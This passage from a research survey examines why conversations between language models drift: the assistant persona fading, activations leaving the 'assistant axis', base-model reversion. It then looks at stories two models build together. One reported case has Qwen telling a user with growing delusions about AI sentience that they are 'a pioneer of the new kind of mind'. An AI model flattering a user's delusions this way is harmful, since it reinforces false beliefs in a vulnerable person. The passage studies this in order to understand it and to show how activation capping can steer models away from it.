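People have proposed six main explanations for drift. Some explain why a conversation moves away from its starting point and others explain where it ends up, so more than one can be right.

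| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Feedback amplifies a small bias | Drift grows from turn to turn, and stops if the models no longer read each other's biased text |
| Attention to the persona prompt fades | Drift grows with the length of the text, whatever it contains, and strengthening the prompt reverses it |
| The model leaves its trained assistant character | Activations move away from their usual assistant values, and holding them there prevents drift |
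| The model reverts to base-model behaviour | Endings resemble what the base model writes, and further post-training makes them rarer |
| Developers left the assistant character unfinished | Models with a more detailed character drift less |
| Training text over-represents certain themes | Different training text leads to different endings, even with the same post-training |

### Small biases and feedback

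On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the bliss pattern in two steps. First, Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. A model that has learned which traits go together in people will add others that fit, which makes Claude "kind of a hippie", slightly inclined to bring up consciousness and spirituality. The inclination is too slight to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. Second, when two copies of Claude answer each other, each reply builds on text that already contains the inclination.

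A toy model shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how spiritual a message is. It starts at 0.02, and every turn multiplies it by the same factor r:

value after 20 turns = 0.02 × r<sup>20</sup>

The value reaches about 0.77 if r is 1.2 but falls to about 0.002 if r is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bias too small to notice in one reply can either grow to dominate a conversation or fade. With r at 1.2, even a bias ten times smaller would reach the same level about 13 turns later.

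The toy model may also explain why one theme crowds out the rest, a result that surprised Fish. Two tendencies that start out equal but grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.1 per turn differ almost sixfold after 20 turns. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Fish similarly guesses that Claude has many tendencies and that the one toward this theme happens to be slightly stronger than the others.

This growth has to stop, since the value would pass 1 at turn 22. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered it. Drift also levels off in a simple model where each turn keeps a fraction r of the existing drift and adds a fixed amount b. It settles at b / (1 − r), which is 0.2 if b is 0.02 and r is 0.9. A reminder that lowered r to 0.8 would halve that level to 0.1.

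Feedback explains the escalation better than it explains the quiet ending of Claude's conversations, as Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out. Agreement may build up along with excitement, and two speakers who agree about everything have less and less to add. Researchers could test this by looking at the token probabilities, which should become steadily more lopsided well before the silence begins.

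### Fading attention to the prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed a mechanical explanation for why models lose an assigned persona. They had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, talk to each other for eight rounds (16 turns) under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful about everything.

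The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A short program scored the model's answer between 0 and 1, in this case by how likely it was to be in French. The probes weren't added to the original conversation, so they couldn't influence it.

Their 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the models gradually stopped following their own instructions within the eight rounds and began to follow their partner's. When the researchers put the joyful model's probe question, about a disappointing experience, to its partner, the answers became more joyful as the conversation went on. The partner had never been told to be joyful, so it could only have picked this up from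 the messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism caused the drift. When a model computes a new token, each of its attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get the prompt's share of attention, π. They measured π in 12 conversations with LLaMA-2-7B, a model a tenth the size of the one that had drifted. In the head they plotted, π stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

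If length alone were responsible, attention to the prompt would decline smoothly. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a 100-token prompt 10% of it at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000. The steps suggest that the partner's text reduces attention to the prompt more than the model's own text does. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified model. In it, the vectors for the language model's own tokens stay within the narrow cone of directions that contains the prompt's vectors, while the vectors for the partner's tokens can point outside the cone and widen it.

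The proposed remedy, called split-softmax, replaces π with π<sup>k</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to keep the total at 1. With k = 0.5, a prompt that was getting 4% of the attention gets 20%. This made LLaMA-2-70B follow its prompt more closely but somewhat lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. For the same drop in score, split-softmax generally did at least as well as repeating the prompt, though repetition worked better late in the conversation.

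Li and colleagues say they showed only that fading attention and drift occur together. The success of the remedy doesn't prove that fading attention causes drift either, because extra attention to the prompt would probably make a model follow it more closely whatever had caused the drift.

### Newer tests of prompt and length

In Leins and colleagues' ADHD experiment, repeating the whole persona slowed the decline by only a little over a third. If the student had only lost track of the prompt, repeating it should have helped more. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept giving fitting answers to direct questions about their persona while their spontaneous talk changed. So newer models can apparently still use the persona's description when asked about it, even after it has stopped shaping the conversation.

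Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happened when a software fault left Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, without any prompt. Paul received scheduled "heartbeat" messages asking it to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these, a user greeted Paul on Discord, and the agent replied as if Paul were somebody else.

The software had included the persona in the system prompt only at the start of a session. On later turns, it kept the conversation history but left out the persona. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive exchanges had displaced the persona, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt for every reply, including a replay of the original conversation.

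When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, which left little room for further heartbeats to make things worse. The sessions that kept the prompt are stronger evidence against a build-up, because even 15 heartbeats did no harm there. Recent conversation could also preserve the persona without the prompt. After a single exchange with a human that was rich in details about Paul, none of 20 sessions lost it.

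These agents reverted to the default assistant, sometimes without any sign of it in the transcript. Of 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally, only one still spoke as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?" The others answered as Claude. Heartbeats are a mild test, though, because they lack the arguments, flattery and persona of a conversation partner.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a text's length from that of its content in *ContextEcho*. They took snapshots of long coding sessions between people and AI agents, then asked models an unrelated question after each snapshot, such as what their favourite programming language was. A model in its usual assistant manner tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might pick Python and praise it. A language model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

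The models also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone doesn't explain the change. A fading persona prompt doesn't explain it either, because the manner the models lost came from their training.

Drift also appeared early. In the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after the first step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none until between steps 5 and 25. Across 57 sessions, the average gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. The toy model's steady multiplication by 1.2 doesn't fit these sessions.

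The absolute size of the effect is uncertain. Five model judges disagreed even about whether Claude Sonnet 5 drifted on average, though all found more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models close to the top score. However, the reminder stated that they had no aesthetic preferences, which practically answers the question about a favourite language.

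### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

1. Each model played 275 roles, from a gamer to an oracle. For every role, it answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers.
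2. A model judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it hadn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
4. They averaged the activations from answers to the same questions without a role, and subtracted the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles.

The result is a direction in the space of activations:

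Assistant Axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the roles)

Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Roles like consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, while bard, ghost and hermit lie near the other.

Moving the activations along the axis changes how the model presents itself. When the researchers told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they moved its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The largest shifts in that direction led Llama and Gemma to write mystical, poetic prose. Some free conversations between Claude models end in similar prose, though Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude.

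They then measured drift in conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per subject, with five personas and 20 topics for each. Conversations ran for up to 15 exchanges, and the assistant model had no system prompt. It stayed close to its usual position when discussing coding and writing but moved well away from it when discussing emotional problems and the nature of AI. The pattern was the same when Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user.

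To find out why, the researchers tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the message before it. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. It moved away when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed it to describe its experience. Users send more messages of this kind in therapy and philosophy conversations, so those conversations drift most.

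This also allows feedback between two models. A human can ask for something practical, such as a checklist, at any moment. When Lu and colleagues instructed Qwen to play a dealer in insider information and then asked it a series of practical questions, it gradually returned to the assistant range. But when two models talk, each model's reply is the latest message for the other. If a mystical message makes a mystical reply likely, the pair can keep exchanging mystical messages indefinitely, even if neither model tends to continue in the style of its own earlier replies.

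### Limiting the activations

If a model misbehaves because it has left the assistant region, keeping it there should help. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers had to apply the formula at several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama) to get a useful effect.

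Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without lowering the models' scores on four ability tests. In one conversation without capping, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages word for word with capping, Qwen hedged its answers. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replay couldn't show how the conversation would have developed if both sides had been free to respond.

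Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with Qwen 3 32B. When they pushed its activations back towards the assistant end after coding-session text, the projection recovered, but the judge's scores for its answers fell by 0.24. A model's activations can therefore look like the assistant's on this measure without the model writing like the assistant. However, they intervened only at layer 32, whereas Lu and colleagues found they needed several layers and got their best results in Qwen from layers 46 to 53. Ding and colleagues also didn't check whether the push had made the text less fluent.

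A more basic limitation of the axis as an explanation of drift is that many conversations end with the models acting very much like assistants. GPT-5.2 drew up frameworks and asked its partner for more details. Models with an assigned persona often drift toward the assistant character. For example, Paul turned into Claude, and models playing hotel customers asked whether there was anything else they could help with.

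### Olmo at different stages of training

Another theory is that two connected assistants fall back into base-model behaviour. Post-training presumably includes few conversations in which the user also writes like an assistant, so the set-up could make a model revert to continuing text as it did before post-training. Base models are prone to loops, and the two tested got stuck in 35 of 50 conversations.

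The researcher who ran the February 2026 survey tested this on Olmo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from all stages of training. Olmo's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then shows it pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning has it write its own answers and rewards the good ones. At each checkpoint, the researcher again ran one conversation from each of the five seed prompts.

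| Stage | What two copies of Olmo wrote |
|---|---|
| Early supervised fine-tuning | Repeated safety guidelines, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Late supervised fine-tuning | Word-for-word loops of two turns in all five conversations |
| Preference training | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story with a moving plot, ideas for a festival |
| Early reinforcement learning | Physics, gene editing, glowing squid |
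| Late reinforcement learning | Sparse "zen" exchanges in four of five conversations |

The loops in supervised fine-tuning consisted of phrases such as "I'm here to assist", or of one model thanking the other for a kind offer. A base model is not especially likely to write these, so the phrases came from training the model to be an assistant, though the tendency to repeat them may come from pre-training.

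Late in reinforcement learning, two copies of the model exchanged lines like "Just being. Together." with a leaf emoji. This fits poorly with the base-model theory, because these checkpoints had the most post-training and an earlier stage had produced far more varied conversations. It also shows that models other than Claude can develop a habit of ending conversations in a quiet, spiritual way.

Five conversations per checkpoint can't establish much more than this. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 96%. The final released model appears to have had only two zen endings out of five, and at turn 30 another of its conversations was still about why we haven't met aliens. The researcher would need about two dozen conversations per checkpoint to reliably tell a rate of 80% from one of 40%. Each stage also changes both the data and the training method, so we couldn't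 tell what caused even a clear difference between stages.

### An unfinished character and the text that fills it

The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) describes how developers created the assistant. They started with a thin description of a helpful, harmless AI that did not yet exist, and left the model to work out who this character was. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist argues that the notable traits of today's assistants came either from developers' early, perhaps thoughtless, choices or from the models' attempts to fill in what was missing.

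This is worse when an assistant calls itself a next-token predictor, because that description leaves open what such a character would want or care about. When two such assistants have no task, their characters give them little to talk about except what they are. This would explain why so many free conversations begin with that topic.

Claude is a difficult case for this explanation. One reader of *the void* points out that Anthropic trained Claude towards a character with a rich set of traits, yet Claude became the best-known example of drift. Alexander's hippie theory fits Claude better, because it attributes drift to the traits Anthropic chose and others that usually accompany them, rather than to a lack of traits. The same reader suggests training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. If this model had none of the usual assistant's problems, developers could suspect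 that they hadn't written their assistant's character coherently enough.

The model has to use its training text to fill in whatever developers leave open, so this explanation complements the one about over-represented themes. Bowman thinks descriptions of language models behaving in a certain way help cause that behaviour. Science fiction has long supplied such descriptions, and since 2025 there have also been many reports of Claude's spiritual conversations. If those reports had a strong effect, Claude models trained after them should reach the bliss ending more often, but Anthropic no longer observed it from the 4.5 generation on. This suggests that later training can outweigh the text, or that the text never had much effect.

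Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that pre-training affects where models go when they leave the assistant character. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to the corresponding base models, which had to complete sentences such as "My job is to". When they pushed the models towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and far fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. So the models had already learned from pre-training text to place helpful professionals and spiritual figures in opposite directions, though this doesn't show that mystics are over-represented in that text. A model that later drifts away from the helpful professional may therefore be more likely to move towards a mystic than towards, say, an accountant.

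### Which explanations survive

Feedback is the best-supported explanation of how drift continues, because a model's state depends so heavily on the last message it received. It can't explain the direction of drift, since the same loop leads GPT-5.2 to frameworks and led Claude Opus 4 to silence. Ko and Geiping found that endpoints depend partly on the model, even with neutral roles, which also suggests that something specific to each model affects the direction. Post-training is the most likely source, and the Olmo checkpoints support this. The hippie theory and the unfinished character are both versions of this explanation, and pre-training text may determine which alternatives a model can easily drift into.

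Fading attention to the system prompt may contribute when a model loses an assigned persona, especially in older models. It explains little about free conversations, where the system prompt contains hardly anything to forget. Leaving the assistant region is consistent with the mystical endings but not the overly helpful ones. A full return to base-model behaviour is the least likely of the six explanations, though the tendency to repeat may be left over from the base model.

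Researchers could separate the first three explanations in one experiment with an open model such as Olmo, by interfering with the conversation in three ways, alone and in combination:

- After each turn, another model rewrites the message in a neutral tone, keeping its content, and both speakers receive only the rewritten version. If feedback through tone drives the drift, it should stop growing.
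- Split-softmax holds attention to the system prompt at its initial level. If fading attention is responsible, the persona should survive.
- Activation capping keeps both models in the assistant region. If leaving that region causes the drift, mystical endings should disappear while assistant-like loops remain.

Testing the explanations that concern training requires new models. Researchers could continue pre-training copies of one base model on different text, for instance with and without stories about AIs talking to each other. They would then post-train one version of each copy with a brief description of the assistant and another with a detailed one. If how the conversations end depends on the pre-training text, the themes in that text matter. If versions trained with the brief description drift further regardless of the pre-training text, then the assistant's unfinished character contributes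 to drift.

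## Stories that two models build together

Some free conversations seem to turn into stories, although nobody asked for a story. Game researchers call a story an emergent narrative if it arises from the characters' interactions rather than a scripted plot. According to *A Coauthorship-Centric History*, the term dates from 1995 and became popular in 1999, when Ruth Aylett published a paper on narrative in virtual environments. In Aylett's approach, the author designs a world and the characters' goals and ways of behaving, and the characters' actions determine the plot.

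The best-known example with language models is Generative Agents, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023. They put 25 characters in a small simulated town, Smallville, and gave each a memory and daily plans. They told one character to want a Valentine's Day party. The invitation spread through conversations between characters over two simulated days, and some of them turned up at the right place and time.

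Two models in a free conversation have nothing like Smallville's map and clock, which no character could change by talking. *A Coauthorship-Centric History* distinguishes playing a character in an authored world from authoring new stories. Two connected models do both at once, so either one can announce a ritual and declare in the same message that it has worked.

### Telling a story from an escalation

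Many conversations between models grow more dramatic without anything happening in them. Five tests help to tell these apart from stories:

- Facts last. What one turn establishes stays true and limits what later turns can say.
- Somebody has a goal and could fail to reach it.
- An obstacle stands in the way, and a speaker can't remove it just by saying so.
- Events have consequences, so that afterwards somebody can or must do something different.
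- Later events depend on earlier ones. If we delete or move an event, what follows stops making sense.

If two speakers describe a storm in ever grander terms for ten turns, we could shuffle most of the turns without anyone noticing. The order would matter if the storm sank the island's only boat while someone needed a doctor from the mainland.

### The colour called synchroil

In the February 2026 survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour and a set of rituals for it. The researcher published excerpts, and these show the following steps:

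| Step | Who proposes | Who accepts | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Sonnet vows to prefer insight to performance, then asks for a colour never seen before that vibrates with "mutual recognition" | Grok says it perceives the colour and names it synchroil, from "sync" and "roil" | The colour has a name, a texture and a feeling |
| Covenant | Not clear from the excerpts | Both later treat it as binding | Five clauses say how to honour the colour |
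| Ritual | Sonnet announces a "rite of encoding", by which anyone who reads the transcript owes the colour a debt | Grok confirms that the message is loose in the world and writes its own version | The pair now address future readers |
| Remark | Sonnet says they are reworking their own outputs and might do better to stop | Grok agrees and chooses "PATH B" | The ritual ends |
| Silence | Sonnet sends a wave emoji between two squares, then adds "Synchroil rests" | Grok repeats each message | Nothing |

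The transcript is strongest at keeping established facts consistent. Both models use the same name for the colour throughout. Sonnet vows early on to flag uncertainties, and Grok repeats this in its message to future readers as a vow to "flag fractures". Grok also cites the covenant when it agrees to stop.

The story is weak on goals and obstacles. The goal is to spread the invented colour to other readers, but Grok reports success at once, so no effort is needed. In the excerpts, neither model rejects a proposal. The debt has no consequences either, because nobody ever has to settle it. The ritual depends only loosely on the colour, since a covenant and a rite could follow any invented object.

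Only Sonnet's remark changes what happens next. The researcher comments that Grok doesn't care about the remark, but Grok replies that the diagnosis "pierces clean" and gives up the myth. If there is a story here, it is about two speakers who get carried away until one of them notices. It is a thin story, because Grok doesn't resist the objection, and stopping leads the two models to exchange symbols, which is how many free conversations end anyway.

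The same survey contains a better example, from two copies of Olmo partway through post-training. A character named Kael finds that glowing grass has spread from a crater into a village, where it makes the people it touches reveal their secrets. A soldier admits to following a man named Vorin out of fear. The other model then continues with a weaver who confesses to making the flags that Vorin burned. The grass causes the confessions, which draw on a backstory that both models follow. No character has a plan yet that could fail, but these turns would be harder to reorder than the synchroil ones.

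### What one model supplies alone

We can credit a story to both models only if we know what one of them would have written with a partner who added nothing. Anthropic came close to testing this when it examined how Claude Mythos Preview responds to a user who types nothing but "hi" in every turn.

Among earlier Claude models, Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop replying and then sent "[No response]". Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number as the count rose, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

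Mythos Preview often wrote serial stories. It spent roughly seven turns recognizing the pattern, chose a form of entertainment, and then escalated it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Its replies usually shrank eventually to an emoji or a "hi". In one serial, the animals of a land called Hi-topia set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". In a published instalment, a hedgehog and a crab get engaged while a sloth is still trying to finish saying "hi".

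These serials vary in how well they do on the tests. In one, a crow with a grudge finally says "hi", which is meaningful only because the crow had refused before. In another, a tower gains a floor with every "hi", rising past the clouds, Mars and Saturn, and the story does nothing but escalate. Mythos Preview wrote most of the published summaries itself, and a phrase like "redemption arcs" may make a plot sound tidier than it was.

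The user contributed the milestones, since each "hi" advanced the count. The user's refusal to say anything else also became material for the stories. Many of them deal with loneliness or a wish to be heard, and Mythos Preview kept trying to get the user to say a different word.

Still, one model supplied the cast, the villain and the plot. When two copies of Mythos Preview talked freely, any small project they invented faded within a few turns. A story may develop further with a passive partner than with an active one that keeps commenting on the conversation. This is only a guess, because the two set-ups also differ in length and opening instructions. It would be easy to test by giving the model the same story opening with a copy of itself, with a "hi" partner, and with no partner.

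### Two models, two people, or one of each

*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of two models writing fiction. Pairs of writers took turns adding about 27 words to a story, for at most ten exchanges. Two instances of the same model wrote 80 stories, two people wrote 36, and a person and a model wrote 97. All pairs received the same instructions. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

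To find out whose ideas shaped the story, the researchers used surprisal. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, computed how improbable each token was, in bits, and they averaged this over a turn. If T is a turn, C the story before it and F the partner's next turn, then

novelty = s(T given C) − s(T alone)

transience = s(F given C and T) − s(F given C)

resonance = novelty − transience

A turn that introduces a dragon might score 6 bits per token on its own and 5 given the story so far, so its novelty is −1. A novelty closer to zero means that the earlier story helped less in predicting the turn. If the partner uses the dragon, the dragon turn makes the reply easier to predict. The reply might score 3 bits instead of 4, so transience is −1 and resonance is 0. If the partner ignores the dragon, transience is about 0 and resonance falls to about −1.

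The researchers also expressed the drop in the reply's surprisal as a percentage, which they call uptake. In the dragon example it is 25%.

| Who writes the turn | Who replies | Average uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 38.4% |
| Person | Model | 30.0% |
| Person | Person | 17.2% |
| Model | Person | 12.0% |

Models build on what they have just received much more closely than people do. The earlier story also predicted the models' turns better, reducing a turn's surprisal by 50–64% in the model pairs, depending on the model, compared with about 30% for people. Two models therefore write a story in which each turn follows smoothly from the last and adds little from outside the story.

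To test whether surprising turns have more influence, Fundal and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts resonance from novelty. Resonance already contains novelty, so a slope of 1 means that surprising turns get the same uptake as predictable ones. The slope was 1.07 for human pairs and 0.96 for model pairs. In model pairs, an extra bit of surprise went with only about 0.04 bits less uptake, and the upper end of the slope's confidence interval was 0.999, just below 1.

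The mixed pairs had the steepest slope, 1.22. Part of this must come from who replies to whom, because people wrote the more surprising turns and models, which take up nearly everything, replied to them. The slope would be steep even if models were no more likely to take up surprising ideas than other ideas.

Uptake covers only the next turn, so we can't tell from these numbers whether a dragon from turn 3 still matters at turn 17. The study also didn't include stories in which a single instance wrote every turn, so we can't tell what the second instance added.

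### Several agents against one writer

Other experiments do compare groups with a single writer, but the groups have more than two agents. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, had three agents write 300-word science fiction stories and revise them over three rounds. In the version they recommend, the agents comment on each other's first drafts but never see how the others revise. With Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, a GPT-4o judge gave these stories about 4.0 out of 5, and a single agent's stories about 3.5. Stories by agents that read each other's developing drafts scored between 3.7 and 3.9.

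The single agent made one attempt without revising it, so its lower score may reflect less work rather than the lack of a partner. A fair comparison would use one agent that drafts, criticises and revises with the same number of tokens.

Li and colleagues also argue that reading others' drafts makes writers converge, but their results barely support this. The two methods scored 0.441 and 0.435 on semantic novelty, and the agents that shared drafts did slightly better on one measure of diversity. The novelty scores also compare each story with about a thousand older science fiction novels, not with the other agents' stories, so three agents could all score well and still write the same plot.

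*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes longer fiction with a separate agent for each character. At each step the characters propose actions, a critic sends weak proposals back, and a narrator picks the actions that fit and writes a paragraph. The system keeps a record of facts, such as whether the character Lucia is still holding back a letter.

Without intervention, the characters became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the system replaces any goal they haven't reached by then. The new goals also began to repeat after about 40 steps, so every 40 steps the system moves the conflict into another area of life, for example from work to family. Model judges made 84 critical comments per 20-page story with the goal changes and 119.5 without them.

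A single Claude Opus 4.7 writing in one pass received 208 comments at 20 pages and about 201 at 100 pages, while the full system received 84 and 86. The system also scored higher on a 100-point rubric, by 82.6 to 76.8 at 20 pages and 79.6 to 71.0 at 100. These averages combine scores for sentences, chapters and whole stories, and the system's advantage came from the sentences and chapters. For whole stories alone, the single writer scored 87.1 and the system 86.2 at 20 pages, and the two were about as close at 100.

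Ho and colleagues tested only five stories per length, and their system made many more model calls than the single writer. Their result supports a process that uses a critic, a narrator and many model calls, but it provides little evidence about two characters talking on their own.

### Richer stories with more contradictions

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how a story's characters make decisions, and tested each version with and without a planner and a separate memory of facts. One agent narrated in every version. It either decided what all the characters did or received proposals for the four supporting characters, from one agent playing all four or from four agents playing one each. The player's character, the fifth, followed a fixed schedule of choices. The researchers ran 12 models from 42 starting situations, for up to 20 steps.

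They scored consistency and richness separately, each out of 100. Consistency is the estimated share of stories with no contradiction so far, averaged over the 20 steps. Richness combines how often important developments occur with how varied they are, so a story in which nothing happens can be perfectly consistent and still score low on richness.

For the six strongest models, using four separate character agents raised richness by 14.6 points compared with the narrator alone and lowered consistency by 2.7. Using a single agent shared by the characters raised richness by 9.2 and lowered consistency by 3.2. Attempts also broke off early more often when each character had its own agent. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since average richness ranged from 40.8 for Grok 4.3 to 68.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

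Such problems often appear only after a story has run for a while. Of these models' stories that contradicted themselves within 20 steps, 56% first did so after step 10. The separate memory didn't reliably help, perhaps because the models could already read the whole story.

### What a director adds

Some systems add a director, an agent that coordinates the characters. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes one in which a director guides the role-play and another agent then rewrites the record as finished prose. *StoryBox* (2025) also simulates the characters first, then has a storyteller write up the events. Both systems separate deciding what happens from deciding how to tell it.

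Chen and colleagues' planner acts much like a director, turning the proposed actions into up to 12 linked events before the narrator writes. With the strongest models, it added about 5 points of richness when the characters had separate agents, but almost nothing when the narrator decided everything. So a planner seems to help most when there are independent proposals to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' planner also lowered consistency by about 5 points overall, and it lowered richness by 5.9 points for the Qwen models, most of which were smaller and older.

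A director also weakens the claim that a story is emergent. If it only determines whether an action succeeds, the plot can still come from the characters, as it can with a game master in a tabletop game. Ho and colleagues' goal generator goes further, because it switches the story's focus to the family. That may well make a better book, but the change in the plot comes from the schedule rather than from the characters.

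### Elias and the lighthouse

Language models can repeat the same names and settings from story to story, which is hard to notice when reading only one. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 20,000 times, without giving a subject. Of the resulting stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in published novels.

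The researchers searched the training data of Olmo, one of the four models. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3% in the example conversations to 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Post-training may therefore have amplified a small group of stories, though nobody has tested this by retraining the model without those stories.

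Stories can share words without sharing a plot. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared plots directly, using stories from ten models and stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts. Each comparison tested which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to a reference story's. The human-written candidate was closer than the model-written one 9–17% of the time when a model wrote the reference, and 31% of the time when a person did. People's stories varied so much that a given one was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Higher temperatures and instructions to avoid the usual plots made little difference.

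A second agent can remove some of the repetition. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) added a reviewer that checked names against a database and asked for changes when one came up too often. The chance that two characters from a model's stories shared a name fell from about 7% to 1%. Banning a model's 20 favourite names worked less well, because new favourites replaced them. After the ban, Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times. Changing a character's name doesn't change the plot, though, and the researchers don't claim that the plots became more varied.

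These results matter for two-model stories because both models may draw on the same story ideas. If one proposes a lighthouse and the other a keeper named Elias, either might have written the scene alone, even though it looks like teamwork. Fundal and colleagues measured how turns connect within a story, not how much plots vary between stories. To measure that variation, someone would have to run a pair many times from the same opening and compare the plots with those of a single writer.

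### Stories that became public

People played a large part in the most famous model-to-model stories. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and programmer, began publishing the *Infinite Backrooms*, conversations between two instances of Claude 3 Opus. The prompts had the models explore a simulated computer terminal, so people chose the setting and much of the style. The models wrote the text, which included a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Bowman's attempts to get similar prophecies with similar prompts mostly failed, possibly because the model or the exact wording differed, or because people chose which transcripts to share.

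Truth Terminal was even further removed from two models talking. Ayrey trained a Llama model on material that included the *Backrooms* conversations and supervised its account on the social network X. In October 2024 somebody else created a cryptocurrency named after the mock religion, and the account promoted it. The story of an AI that founded a religion and grew rich depended on one person choosing the training text, another creating the coin and many more buying it. It meets the consequences test better than anything in the synchroil transcript, but people brought about most of the consequences.

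Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents, gave them personas and could tell them what to post, so a striking post may not have been the agent's own idea. According to the February survey, conversations about consciousness were among the most upvoted on the site. Votes affect which posts visitors notice, and an agent that reads popular posts may write more like them.

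The researcher also built a private copy of the set-up, using Moltbook's main prompts and a sample of its data, and let Claude agents talk in a thread. After about 20 turns, they too were discussing consciousness. This makes it plausible that agents wrote some of the public posts on consciousness without a person asking for the topic, though the prompts and sample data came from Moltbook. The agents in the thread reworded one idea rather than building a story. One wrote that the cosmos was learning to be self-aware together, another added "symphonically", and the first changed that to "harmonically".

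## Whether models track what their partner knows

Two models writing a story together can both read everything relevant to it, but in a negotiation or a lesson, each speaker knows something the other doesn't. A good speaker mentions what the partner is missing and skips what they already know. This takes theory of mind, though a model without it can still produce a transcript that seems to account for what its partner knows.

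Evidence that a model tracks what its partner knows falls into three levels. The weakest is talk about minds, such as "I understand how you feel", which is common in free conversations between models. Correct answers to questions about what a speaker knows or believes are better evidence. The strongest evidence is a model changing its messages to fit what its partner knows.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model playing a hotel clerk may write that it understands the guest's concerns and, if a researcher asks, correctly answer that the guest hasn't heard about the late-checkout offer. Its next message may still ask whether the guest wants "the offer" without explaining what that is.

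### False-belief tests

Psychologists have long tested children with stories like this one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who says "in the basket" has separated what Sally believes from what is true.

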